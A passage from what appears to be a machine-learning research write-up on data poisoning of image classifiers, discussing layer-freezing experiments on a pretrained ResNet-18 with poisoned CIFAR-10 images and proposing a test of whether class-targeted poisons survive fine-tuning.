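The same omission limits *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, which examined which layers matter by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with some layers fixed. With autoregressive noise, accuracy was 79.27% when the first two of the four blocks were fixed, but only 12.41% when the last two were. With error-minimising noise, the figures were 64.93% and 43.15%. With clean data, accuracy was over 90% whichever pair of blocks was fixed.

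Their explanation is that early layers trained on natural images respond mainly to the broad structures in them, while the perturbations are mostly finer detail. In the first two blocks, the features of a clean image and its poisoned version had a cosine similarity above 0.98, so very little of the perturbation reached the layers that were still learning.

Adversarial poisons may be harder to filter out because their perturbations contain patterns that other networks also use. A pretrained network might therefore pass these patterns on to its later layers, which could make a fixed mapping especially effective. Fine-tuning usually replaces the last layer. If the pretrained network represents every perturbed cat as a frog, the new layer can fit the training labels by attaching "cat" to frog features, and would then classify real frogs as cats. With an untargeted poison, the perturbed cats might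 resemble several different classes, so the new layer would have no such simple solution.

The published ImageNet poison is convenient for testing whether the class-targeted advantage survives pretraining, because Fowl and colleagues crafted it on a public pretrained ResNet-18 that a scraper could easily download as a starting point. Wang and colleagues found that starting from the same weights matters for error-minimising noise. When they crafted the noise for one set of pretrained weights, victims that started from those weights reached 28% accuracy, while victims that started from other weights reached at least 45%. The test would therefore fine-tune both matching and non-matching networks on the class-targeted and untargeted poisons.
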